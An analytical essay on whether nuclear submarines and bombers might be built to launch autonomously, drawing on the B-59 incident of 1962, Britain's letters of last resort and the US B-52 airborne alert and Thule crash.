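# Nuclear submarines and bombers that could launch on their own once war seems to have begun

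## What it means for a submarine or bomber to launch without an order

Countries with nuclear weapons keep some of them aboard submarines and bombers, largely so that an enemy who strikes first cannot destroy them all at once. The crews normally fire only when the national leadership orders it. Oliver Guest's *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), published by the think tank Rethink Priorities, describes a scenario in which humans keep central command of the nuclear forces, while individual submarines or bombers can also launch by themselves, "such as if a nuclear war appears to have started". Guest does not specify what signs the machine would rely on, but flashes, shock waves and loss of radio contact are the obvious candidates.

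As far as public sources show, no state has built a submarine or bomber that can launch nuclear weapons without an order. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, Hruby and Miller (2021) wrote that no autonomous nuclear weapons then existed and that humans operated all the submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear arms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Neither statement rules out a secret programme, which would be hard to detect because a software change leaves little that outsiders could photograph.

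Guest left open whether national leaders would think such a system a good idea, and whether the survivability of nuclear weapons will fall so far that such an extreme measure becomes worth taking. Survivability here means the ability of nuclear forces and their command links to withstand an attack and still be able to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's first nuclear attack, and the prospect of one is supposed to deter that attack.

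Guest's rough guess is also that AI, short of a transformative kind, makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely than it would otherwise be. He attributed about 30% of that increase to delegating launch decisions to machines, so delegation of every kind makes nuclear war about 9% more likely. Lone submarines and bombers account for only part of that 9%. He attributed the largest share of the increase, 45%, to AI that weakens second strikes, which might also tempt a state to delegate launch decisions. These figures are one person's impressions with no model behind them, and the publisher labels the post as quick work.

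### Why a patrol differs from a missile in flight

Machines already guide nuclear weapons for most of their journey. A ballistic missile steers itself by inertial instruments, sometimes with help from the stars. Nobody can call it back after launch. This raises the question of what an autonomous submarine would add.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform, such as a submarine, an aircraft or a missile launcher, carries and fires the weapon. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that takes the warhead to its target and does not return. By the time a delivery vehicle is on its way, somebody has normally decided to use nuclear weapons, and the automation carries out that decision. But a submarine or bomber can patrol for days or months when nobody has yet decided whether to use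 them. If it has no crew, the paper argues, the leaders who sent it out have in effect handed the choice of starting a nuclear war to a mixture of its radio links and onboard software.

The line between delivery vehicles and platforms blurs when a delivery vehicle can loiter, since it behaves like a platform while it waits for permission to strike. Guest's post mentions the Russian "Poseidon submarine" as a possible example of an autonomous platform, though Guest adds that the arguments for this are very speculative. But Poseidon is a torpedo, so it is a delivery vehicle.

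An uncrewed submarine or bomber need not decide for itself whether to launch. Operators could control it by radio and program it to return home if the link failed. This design is fail-safe, because losing command leads away from launch. In a fail-deadly design, such as the one in Guest's scenario, losing command leads towards launch. An intruder could still take over a fail-safe vehicle. Horowitz and colleagues point to the American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011, and note that an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to shut the system down if an intruder takes control. Cutting the radio link closes some of the intruder's ways in, but operators can then no longer recall the vehicle.

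### How an order reaches a crew

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the equipment, people and procedures that warn of an attack, support the leader's decision and pass on the orders. The American system is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces an order through it roughly as follows.

Satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Officers there judge how reliable the warning is and, if they find it credible, bring the president into a conference with advisers. The president, who alone may order nuclear use, would have less than ten minutes to choose. A code on a plastic card proves the president's identity to the Pentagon's command centre, whose staff then turn the choice into an encrypted message. The message is reportedly about 150 characters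 long and contains the strike plan, the time of launch, codes that prove the order genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it takes about a minute.

Aboard a submarine, officers open a safe and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. The captain and the executive officer take the firing key from a safe, and the launch reportedly needs four people. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived, while land-based missiles could launch in two minutes.

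The basic rule is positive control, which means that nobody uses a weapon without an authentic order to do so. If a crew receives no order, it does not fire.

Seawater absorbs most radio waves, and Horowitz and colleagues note that undersea links have short range and carry little data. Longer or faster communication depends on relays at the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam. The Pentagon's 150-character launch order is short enough for an undersea link. Replying is riskier, because a submarine is safe only while nobody knows where it is, and an enemy could detect its transmission. A crew on patrol therefore mostly listens. Headquarters may not know whether a message got through, and the crew cannot ask whether headquarters is still there without risking detection. Bombers can use radio more easily, but they also depend on links that an enemy would like to cut.

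Those links are most likely to fail at the start of a war. Nuclear explosions or precise conventional weapons could destroy them, and a cyberattack could disable them. Hruby and Miller add that the links might be damaged by accident, since nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share the same communications. An attacker may also target the leaders themselves. Strategists use the term "decapitation" for an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their links to the forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) compared the American command system to a nervous system, without which the missiles, submarines and bombers could be paralysed, however many survived.

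The United States has backups, including an airborne command post that is always ready to take off within minutes and a separate fleet of aircraft that can relay orders to submarines. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wanted much more of this, and in *Loose Cannons* (2020) he called for a robust and enduring command system as the basis of retaliation. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber-security analyst Kenneth Geers are less hopeful. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), they argue that building networks to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive even if engineers knew how, whereas giving out authority in advance costs next to nothing.

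### A scale of delegation

Between a crew that waits for an order and a machine that needs none lie several intermediate arrangements:

1. Order required: the crew fires only when an authentic order arrives.
2. Human predelegation: a commander holds authority in advance and judges when the stated circumstances have come about.
3. Standing order: a crew that has lost contact opens instructions written beforehand and carries them out.
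4. Machine alert: software concludes that war has begun and tells the crew, who decide.
5. Machine launch: software reaches the same conclusion and fires.

The United States has used more of this scale than its present rules suggest. In the 1950s it had almost no early warning and no efficient way to pass a presidential order to the forces, so President Eisenhower relied on predelegation. In 1956 he allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 certain senior commanders could authorise nuclear use in reply to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. From 1957 to 1968, as Knight-Boyle recounts, a set of orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. These orders were close to the third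 step, in which humans remain in the chain but have little left to decide. President Johnson revised the orders after his advisers unanimously urged him to.

It is less certain how fully the country has withdrawn predelegated authority. Knight-Boyle reports that later governments removed it altogether, with the last formal case apparently ending in 1992. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public record does not show whether any remains.

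A crew can also have the authority to launch without the physical ability, or the reverse. A commander who is to act when every link is dead must already have whatever is needed to launch, because a lock that opens only with a code from headquarters would prevent it. Knight-Boyle states that American submarine crews kept the technical means to fire without contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded device to their missiles. (The document cited for this is an annual report from February 1995, which can show that the work was planned but hardly that it was finished.) An uncrewed submarine able to fire after its leaders were dead would likewise have to carry its own unlocking codes, or weapons with no such lock, throughout every patrol, including in peacetime.

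Whether a leader gives advance launch authority to an officer or a machine, the leader has decided beforehand, but the officer or machine must judge whether the conditions for launch have been met. Eisenhower's instructions applied "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision, and the word "clearly" left a great deal to the officer's judgment. A commander could weigh the reports against current politics and what the other side stood to gain. Software needs a threshold, which somebody has to set years earlier without having seen a nuclear war begin.

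Leaving the final choice to a crew, as the fourth step does, is a limited safeguard because people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, a habit researchers call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operators of American Patriot air defence batteries had the final say over firing, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft because of mistaken signals from their automated radars. Army investigators, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, described a culture of "trusting the system without question". A submarine crew with no other news from the surface would have less information to check an alert against than the Patriot operators had.

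### Always and never

Every arrangement on the scale is a compromise between two demands. Leaders want nuclear weapons that will always fire on a valid order, at any hour and even after a nuclear attack on the country, but will never go off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this "always/never dilemma", a phrase he credited to Feaver, in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, and concluded that the military had "been asked to do the impossible". The blogger Milan reproduces Sagan's passage on the dilemma in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

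A submarine that has received no messages for a day may have lost contact because war has destroyed its headquarters, or because an aerial has broken or a transmitter ashore has lost power in peacetime. Under positive control, it holds its fire in either case, which prevents a mistaken launch in peacetime but also prevents retaliation in war. Software that launches when the submarine's sensors and silent radio suggest war would retaliate in some wars where the submarine otherwise would not have, and this is the extra "always". But unless the evidence separates war from peace perfectly, it would also launch in some cases where no war has begun. A stricter threshold makes mistaken launches rarer but failures to retaliate more common. Better sensors make this tradeoff less severe, but no threshold eliminates it.

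A launch in peacetime is a much worse error than a failure to retaliate, because it may start the war that everyone was trying to avoid, while a failure to retaliate comes after deterrence has already broken down. Supporters of delegation can reply that the failure matters beforehand, since an enemy who expects no retaliation has more reason to attack. This is a serious argument and the reason predelegation existed, but it is weaker for submarines than for missiles in silos. A missile in a silo may have to be launched within minutes or be destroyed, but an undetected submarine can wait for a surviving official to reach a transmitter.

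Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, to "always" and "never", and think that predelegation sacrifices some of it along with some of the "never". A machine might preserve civilian control better than a general would. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, who headed the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground, though no one had clearly given him the authority to make that decision. Software will not exceed its instructions out of conviction. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation could for this reason appeal to a regime that fears a coup and wants only a few trusted people near its weapons. But while automation reduces the danger of disobedience, it increases the danger of misreading the evidence, because nobody is aboard to notice that something is wrong.

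### Which states might accept the risk

Autonomous launch may make retaliation more certain, but it also raises the risk of a launch that nobody ordered. Horowitz and colleagues' central claim is that the more a country fears it could not retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more attractive risky automation will look to it. A state confident of its second strike gains little and takes on the chance of a catastrophic accident, so they expect the United States to stay with human control. A state that doubts its second strike might automate its early warning, send out uncrewed platforms that can stay on patrol longer, or let machines take over more of the launch process. Horowitz and colleagues offer this as a general tendency and do not expect every insecure state to do all of it.

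The summary of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume edited by Boulanin (2019), describes as worrisome a case in which a state adopts untested technology only because it thinks another state's AI could defeat its retaliation. That belief may be enough to prompt this even if the state's forces are actually safe.

The claim runs together two fears that call for different remedies. A state may fear for its leaders and their communications while its submarines remain well hidden. Autonomous launch answers that fear directly, since the submarines survive and lack only an order. Or a state may fear that an enemy can find and sink the submarines. Autonomous launch does little for a submarine that is already on the seabed, and helps only if the machine fires before the torpedo arrives, which means firing earlier and on thinner evidence. Guest's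 second question, about falling survivability, therefore has a different answer depending on what has become vulnerable. Hruby and Miller keep the two apart in their list of motives for automated retaliation, where the death or isolation of a leader is one entry and the loss of the weapons another. (Their third is a belief that war will move too fast for people.)

States with weak second-strike forces often have less money, fewer satellites and poorer warning systems than their rivals. The governments most drawn to autonomous launch may therefore be among those least able to build a machine that can distinguish a war from an equipment fault, such as a broken aerial.

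But nuclear weapons also tend to make the people responsible for them cautious. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge a strong organisational preference for human control, which could outweigh insecurity even in a frightened state. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership, seems to fit their claim about insecure states best, but it illustrates the claim better than it tests it because they had Perimeter in mind when they framed it. A fairer test would be to examine what other insecure states have done with their submarines, bombers and launch rules, and whether secure states have held back.

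## Submarine crews cut off from orders: B-59 in 1962 and Britain's sealed letters

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 could not reach Moscow, heard explosions close to the hull and apparently decided that war had begun. He had a nuclear torpedo aboard. An autonomous submarine would have to make much the same judgement, and B-59 is probably the best-documented case of people making it. Britain has planned for a worse situation, in which an attack has destroyed the country. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if that happens.

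### The hunt for B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of naval documents (Burr and Blanton, 2002), gives the yield of the nuclear torpedoes as 15 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American sailors who hunted the submarines did not know that any of them had nuclear weapons.

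Accounts conflict on when the captains could use the nuclear torpedo. Stricker (2023), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes a vice-admiral's spoken instructions before the voyage, as recalled by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded the sister submarine B-4. The captains could use the weapon if an attack holed the hull under water, if gunfire holed it on the surface, or if Moscow gave the order. The admiral then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. By this account, the captains had predelegated authority. But when Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, told his crew during the hunt to prepare the nuclear torpedo's tube, the officer responsible for the weapon replied that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, an arrangement known as positive control. Burr and Blanton relate that Shumkov wanted to impress the political officer and did not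 intend to fire, since the explosion would have destroyed B-130 too. Each nuclear torpedo had an officer who slept beside it and held the only keys for loading it.

The brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard B-59. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, describes the voyage's effects on the boats and the men. The submarines were designed for cold water, but the sea near Cuba was 30 to 32°C. The compartments reached 50°C and the engine rooms up to 65°C. Carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal level, drinking water ran short and sailors fainted at their posts. Seals and cooling systems failed, and water seeped in. B-59, a diesel submarine, also had to come up regularly to recharge its batteries, but American aircraft kept interrupting it.

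Communications were poor throughout. The crews learned about the crisis mainly from snatches of American public radio, from which they could tell that the situation was tense but not how close war was. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, quotes one of the captains on the attempts to reach headquarters: "It was like Moscow doesn't exist." Shortly before, the captains had received orders to open a continuous channel to Moscow. They could take this as a sign that fighting was about to start, so the silence that followed was more alarming than an ordinary radio failure.

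To prevent a misunderstanding, the US Navy announced on 24 October that its ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" over a submerged submarine, which should then surface on an easterly course. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University, the State Department sent this notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said they never received it. Not all the signals were harmless. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer USS Beale, recalled that the crew resented having only practice charges to drop. According to a press report on the Archive's site, he said they instead pushed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in place until the cardboard fell apart deep under water, so that the grenades went off next to the hull.

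The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, a young officer who led B-59's radio-intercept team, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. The explosions went on for about four hours, and Orlov felt as if he were sitting in a metal barrel that somebody was hitting with a sledgehammer. A much stronger blast followed. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," Savitsky shouted, adding that they would sink the American ships even if they died doing it. But he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

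American records support Orlov's timing. Stricker has the Beale finding the submarine at 4:49 in the afternoon and B-59 surfacing at 8:59, a little over four hours later. (Stricker dates this to 29 October, but the destroyer's log shows the 27th.)

B-59 was still in danger after it surfaced at night among American warships. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers keep watch on the surface. According to Arkhipov, one of them switched on searchlights a few seconds before opening fire with its cannon. The glare blinded the men on the bridge, and Savitsky could not give orders or understand what was happening. When his sight returned, he saw that the shots were passing alongside the boat. Arkhipov pointed out that a captain might instead have dived by instinct after the first burst. Once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked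 whether the aircraft had been aiming at it or past it.

In a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the Archive, Ketov said that Savitsky did order an urgent dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, because he believed the war had started. The signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, as summarised in Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that Gary Slaughter, an ensign on the destroyer USS Cony, was signalling an apology with a lamp. B-59 recharged its batteries, dived without warning the next day and escaped.

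### What the witnesses dispute

Arkhipov was the only person who had been on the tower and later spoke about it in public. Savitsky had died before the 1997 conference. Arkhipov resented the press for publishing Orlov's story and avoided the word "nuclear" except when quoting its headline. He told his audience what the captain could have done but left out the most important part, which was whether he did it. The National Security Archive (2022) reasonably treats this as implicit confirmation, though an old officer defending his service might have spoken the same way if nothing had happened. The report that the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 omits the incident.

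The other witnesses were further away. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov was below deck on B-59, as were Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit, and Viktor Mikhailov, from the navigation team. Orlov says Savitsky gave his order under water, before the decision to surface, while Ketov says he gave it on the tower afterwards. Plokhy, relying largely on Leonenko and Mikhailov, accepts both accounts. In his version, Savitsky called for the torpedo, calmed down, surfaced, and called for it again when the aircraft opened fire. The campaigning newspaper Peace News notes that the two accounts may not contradict each other, since Orlov never described the scene on the surface.

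It is also uncertain how far the order went. In the Archive's reconstruction, the command Savitsky gave on the tower never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In Plokhy's version, Savitsky ordered the crew to close the torpedo doors after regaining his composure, which suggests that preparations had begun. In 2002, Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had ordered anyone to assemble the weapon. Ketov was presumably one of those commanders, so he may have changed his mind over the next ten years or said more once the story was out.

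Witnesses from the brigade support the claim that Arkhipov talked Savitsky down, which is a less formal safeguard than a veto. There is little evidence for the popular version, in which three officers voted on whether to fire and only Arkhipov voted against. Savranskaya said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order, Orlov remembered a consultation, and Plokhy describes an agreement among the three to vote but does not confirm that they ever did.

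Savitsky probably did think for some minutes that war might have begun, and probably did call for the nuclear torpedo. It is unclear how close he came to firing it, and the Russian records of the operation are still secret. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from interviews and declassified documents that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led the Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Orlov thought an accident with the torpedo was a greater danger than a deliberate shot. Either could have led to a nuclear reply, because the American aircraft carriers in the area carried nuclear depth charges.

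### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain has kept one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol at all times since 1969. The fullest insider account of its command arrangements is Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019). Gower, a retired rear admiral, had been the defence ministry's senior policy officer for the system, and he used only information that was already public.

Only the prime minister can order a launch. In a crisis he or she may name deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. The letters are for use if an attack has killed all of these people or wrecked their means of sending orders. Soon after taking office, each prime minister receives a briefing from the Cabinet Office and writes to the commanding officer of each missile submarine. Nobody else knows the contents. Hennessy and Knight (2008) reported that the letter aboard HMS Vanguard lay in a small safe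 inside a larger one fixed to the control room floor.

The government kept the procedure secret until 2008, when the Cabinet Office co-operated with the BBC radio programme *The Human Button*. Officials have since confirmed that the letters exist, that the Cabinet Office administers them and that it does not hold those of earlier prime ministers. They have not confirmed which options a prime minister has. After Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026, the Ministry of Defence received a freedom-of-information request for documents on the options. It replied in July that it held none (tompashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

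The familiar list of four options therefore comes from journalists and historians, and it varies. Pollock, in *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, reproduces one version from a 2002 book review that covered *The Secret State* by the historian Peter Hennessy. In that version, the captain may be told to join the Americans, sail to Australia, destroy Moscow or use his own judgement. *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, from Forces News, lists retaliation, no retaliation, the captain's judgement, and American or Australian command. The older list does not include an explicit order to hold fire, so it is unclear whether prime ministers have always been offered that choice.

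Gower's description of the checks before a captain opens the letter is official in tone but short on detail. The captain must first conclude that a devastating strike may have taken place, and then complete a "most complex and exhaustive process" that has many stages and takes considerable time. Hennessy describes the best-known check in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007). The captain can search for radio broadcasts but cannot safely radio home. One of the last tests, carried out over several days, is whether the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 has stopped broadcasting.

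Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. The report is hard to reconcile with the Radio 4 test, which lasts several days and comes near the end of a long series of checks. Still, the power cut shows that the station can go silent for reasons other than an attack.

On a British submarine, a long silence would be much stronger evidence of disaster than it was on B-59, whose crew was used to bad communications. Gower writes that the British system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years. The Royal Navy runs these drills on every patrol, using separate codes so that nobody can mistake them for a real order. But all of this experience comes from peacetime, and nobody knows how the communication links would fail in a war that left parts of the government alive.

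Gower argues that the letters deter attack regardless of their contents, since an enemy who destroyed the government could never be sure that the captain's orders were to do nothing. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on a British defence blog, calls the letters far less important than people assume. That view has some merit, because they matter only after the prime minister, the deputies and several independent radio routes have all failed. The politicians who might have had to decide disagreed about what to do. James Callaghan, prime minister in the 1970s, said he would have used the weapons if it had become necessary, while Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have found it very difficult.

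### How many people it takes to fire

When a British launch order arrives, two officers other than the captain check that it is genuine. Two people also handle the message at every earlier stage after it leaves the prime minister. The captain then turns a key, according to *It is the Trident submarine captain, not the UK PM* (2019), a notice from the Disarmament and Security Centre, a campaign group. Another officer fires the missiles with a trigger on a pistol-like grip, which a lieutenant commander showed to a reporter for The Guardian's *Onboard a Trident submarine* (2016).

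A launch on a normal order therefore needs at least four people in the submarine, if the two who check the message don't also work the key and the trigger. Many others must at least not interfere, since the crew has to bring the boat to launch depth and hold it there. The number is less certain for a launch under the letter, because no message arrives for two officers to authenticate. According to Gower, the captain determines whether a devastating strike may have occurred. How far the captain has to persuade anyone else is not public.

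A crew that agreed to ignore these procedures could do so. British submarines have never had the further barrier of a permissive action link, a lock that needs a code from outside, and Gower gives the last-resort policy as the reason. Each submarine therefore sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies.

The navy had another objection, at least in earlier decades. When an adviser urged the government to put nuclear weapons under "ironclad" control, the navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, reported this exchange, drawing on a BBC investigation. The BBC's own article, *British nukes were protected by bike locks* by Jones, confirms that the armed forces resisted coded locks and adds that the air force armed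 its bombs with a bicycle-lock key until the late 1990s. After the broadcast, the defence ministry defended its safeguards (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

Ministers still say that only the prime minister controls the use of the weapons, most recently in the written answers quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. The prime minister does have sole authority over their use, but the crew would be physically able to launch them without the prime minister.

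American submarines were in the same position for most of the Cold War. Their crews relied on shared procedures and on keys and triggers in safes, while the air force's bombs and land-based missiles had coded locks. The World Socialist Web Site traces the later requirement for a code from outside the submarine to a commission in 1991, and both it and Knight-Boyle say the work was completed in 1997. The two navies operate the same type of missile, but Britain gives priority to always being able to retaliate and the United States to never launching without authorization. An American captain with a British-style letter ordering retaliation could not carry it out unless someone ashore or in the air survived to send the code.

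### What a machine would have to copy

The crew of B-59 did several things that kept the submarine from firing its nuclear torpedo, and under the British procedure a captain is supposed to do most of them deliberately.

| Action | On B-59 | On a British missile submarine | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the evidence | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling | The captain works through many checks | Innocent explanations to test, including unfamiliar ones |
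| Wait | A blocked stairway held Savitsky up for moments | The checks reportedly take days | A delay, and a rule for ending it |
| Surface | Flat batteries left little choice | Surfacing would risk revealing the boat | A rule for when better evidence is worth the exposure |
| Seek other sources | American radio, then a signal lamp | Broadcasts, reportedly including Radio 4 | A way to judge which messages to trust |
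| Refuse | Savitsky dropped his own order | The captain or another officer can decline to act | A separate check with power to stop the launch |

Waiting is the easiest to build in, because a timer can enforce a delay. But B-59 was no longer hidden, its batteries were flat, its air was foul, and its captain thought the next explosion might sink it. A machine in the same position might fire before the delay ended if it were programmed to retaliate before it was lost.

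The signal lamp message would be harder for software to handle. Software can read Morse code, and a modern language model could easily recognise an apology, but it would also have to decide whether to believe it. An enemy about to sink a submarine has good reason to send it a soothing message. Arkhipov could compare the message with what he saw. The Americans were firing past the boat at close range and missing every time, which made little sense if they meant to sink it. A designer would have had to foresee that pattern, or rely on a learned system to interpret something that was probably absent from its training data.

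One option reported for the British letters, "use your own judgement", has no clear equivalent in software. It is an instruction to a particular officer, whom the navy has watched for 20 years. If a prime minister gave the same instruction to a machine, he or she would be leaving the decision to whoever wrote or trained the program. A launch rule in software would also be harder to keep secret than a letter. A prime minister can seal an envelope alone, but technicians would normally have to load and test the rule, and some of them would know what it was.

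There is also a good case for trusting software over a human captain, and B-59 supplies much of the evidence for it. Savitsky was overheated, short of oxygen and sleep, and frightened. Ketov remarked that captains who had been depth-charged before could carry on with a good understanding of their situation, but that for a man without that experience it was "a different matter altogether". Software does not faint or lose its temper, and it might have followed the instructions better than Savitsky did. Ketov's version of the rules allowed use of the torpedo only if an attack had holed the hull or Moscow had ordered it. Neither had happened when Savitsky was shouting for the torpedo, so a rule-based system with those conditions would not have fired it.

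Whether a machine would have fired depends on how it detected a hole in the hull and who wrote its rules. Water was already seeping into the brigade's submarines through seals that had failed in the heat, so a machine that relied on a flooding sensor and nearby explosions could have wrongly registered a hit. The admiral who listed the conditions for firing also advised the captains to use the nuclear weapons first, and Stricker cites evidence that some Soviet officers would have preferred the submarines to fire rather than surface under American pressure. A program written to satisfy these men might have been less cautious than the crew.

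Sherwin concludes that nuclear war did not begin because Arkhipov happened to be on B-59 rather than another submarine. Ketov also credited both "mere chance" and Arkhipov's prudence. If they are right, crews are a poor safeguard, since most submarines have no one like Arkhipov aboard. But the Americans pursued three of the four submarines until they surfaced, and none fired, though all three carried nuclear torpedoes. Two of them, B-130 under Shumkov and B-36 under Aleksei Dubivko, did not have Arkhipov aboard. Three submarines from one brigade are too few to show how often a crew would hold back, but they do count against the idea that only one man's presence prevented a launch.

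The three captains also differed in temperament and experience, so if one made a mistake, the others would not necessarily have made it too. Three submarines running the same software would share its errors, so if the heat, the explosions and the silence from Moscow had led one to fire, the other two, in much the same conditions, would probably have fired as well.

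## Nuclear bombers, from the airborne alert of the 1960s to the B-21

While Soviet submarines were losing touch with Moscow in 1962, the United States had nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, some over the Arctic. Their crews, too, might hear nothing from headquarters in the first minutes of a war, but the air force had decided beforehand that a bomber should fly home if no order came.

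### Turning back unless ordered

American planners in the 1950s feared that a surprise attack would destroy much of the bomber force on the ground. The Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, by Hans Kristensen, explains that the Pentagon responded by keeping some bombers in the air. Armed flights began in 1958, and for much of the next decade up to 12 bombers were airborne at any time. In the best-known programme, Operation Chrome Dome, B-52s flew over the Arctic, the Mediterranean and the North Pacific. Each plane usually carried four B28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones. The B28s aboard a bomber that crashed in 1968 had a yield of 1.1 megatons each, about 70 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

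A bomber flew to a set point outside the Soviet Union's borders. The crew went on to their targets only if they had received an attack order by then and its codes proved genuine. Otherwise they turned back. The air force first called this "fail-safe" and later "positive control". It also allowed commanders to send bombers up on a doubtful warning, because bombers, unlike missiles, would come back if the alarm was false.

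Under positive control, a B-52 turned back unless it received an order to attack, so a broken aerial could only send it home. On a bomber that launched its weapons when it heard nothing, the same fault might lead to a nuclear strike in peacetime. But positive control also has a weakness, because an enemy who destroys or jams the transmitters before the order goes out can turn back the whole force without firing at it.

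A crew that had received an attack order and then heard nothing more would presumably have carried on. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* is a censored copy of instructions issued under President Eisenhower by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. It required the commander to alert "manned retaliatory forces" that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. The crew would have needed a working radio to receive that recall.

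Positive control also depended on crews knowing where they were. A list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, includes a B-52 that strayed 20 degrees off its Arctic course on 23 August 1962. It came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, near a suspected base for fighters with a range of 400 miles. The crew could not have attacked without an order, but a Soviet radar operator could not have known that. The air force chose a less provocative route but had not sent out the orders by October, so bombers flew the old route throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis.

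### The bomber that watched the radar

From 1961, one armed B-52 instead circled in a figure of eight above Thule Air Base in Greenland, where a large radar scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could report whether the base had been destroyed.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, on the night of 24 November 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, lost every line to the air defence headquarters in Colorado, and with them its access to the warning radars. Its commander, General Thomas Power, thought that either the enemy had attacked or several supposedly independent lines, including commercial telephone circuits, had failed at the same moment. Bomber crews across the country started their engines, with instructions not to take off without further orders. Headquarters then radioed a B-52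 near Thule, whose crew confirmed that nobody had attacked the radar station there. The lines had failed because they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

Anyone who wrote a rule for launching on silence would also face Power's difficulty. If each of three lines fails on one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three will be down together on about one day in a million. A program could reasonably treat such a silence as strong evidence of attack. But if all three lines pass through the same relay station, they will fail together whenever the station does. The engineers in 1961 believed they had separate lines, so they would have unknowingly given a program the wrong figure.

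On 21 January 1968 the B-52 over Thule caught fire. One of the pilots had stowed foam cushions over a heating vent, and when the crew grew cold he opened a valve that drew hot air from the engines, which ignited the cushions. At 15:22 the captain reported the fire to Thule's air traffic controllers and asked to land. Within five minutes the extinguishers were empty, the electricity had failed and smoke hid the instruments. The crew waited until they were above the lights of the base, then baled out, and six of the seven survived. The empty bomber continued north, turned through 180 degrees and hit the sea ice about 7.5 miles west of the base at 15:39. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

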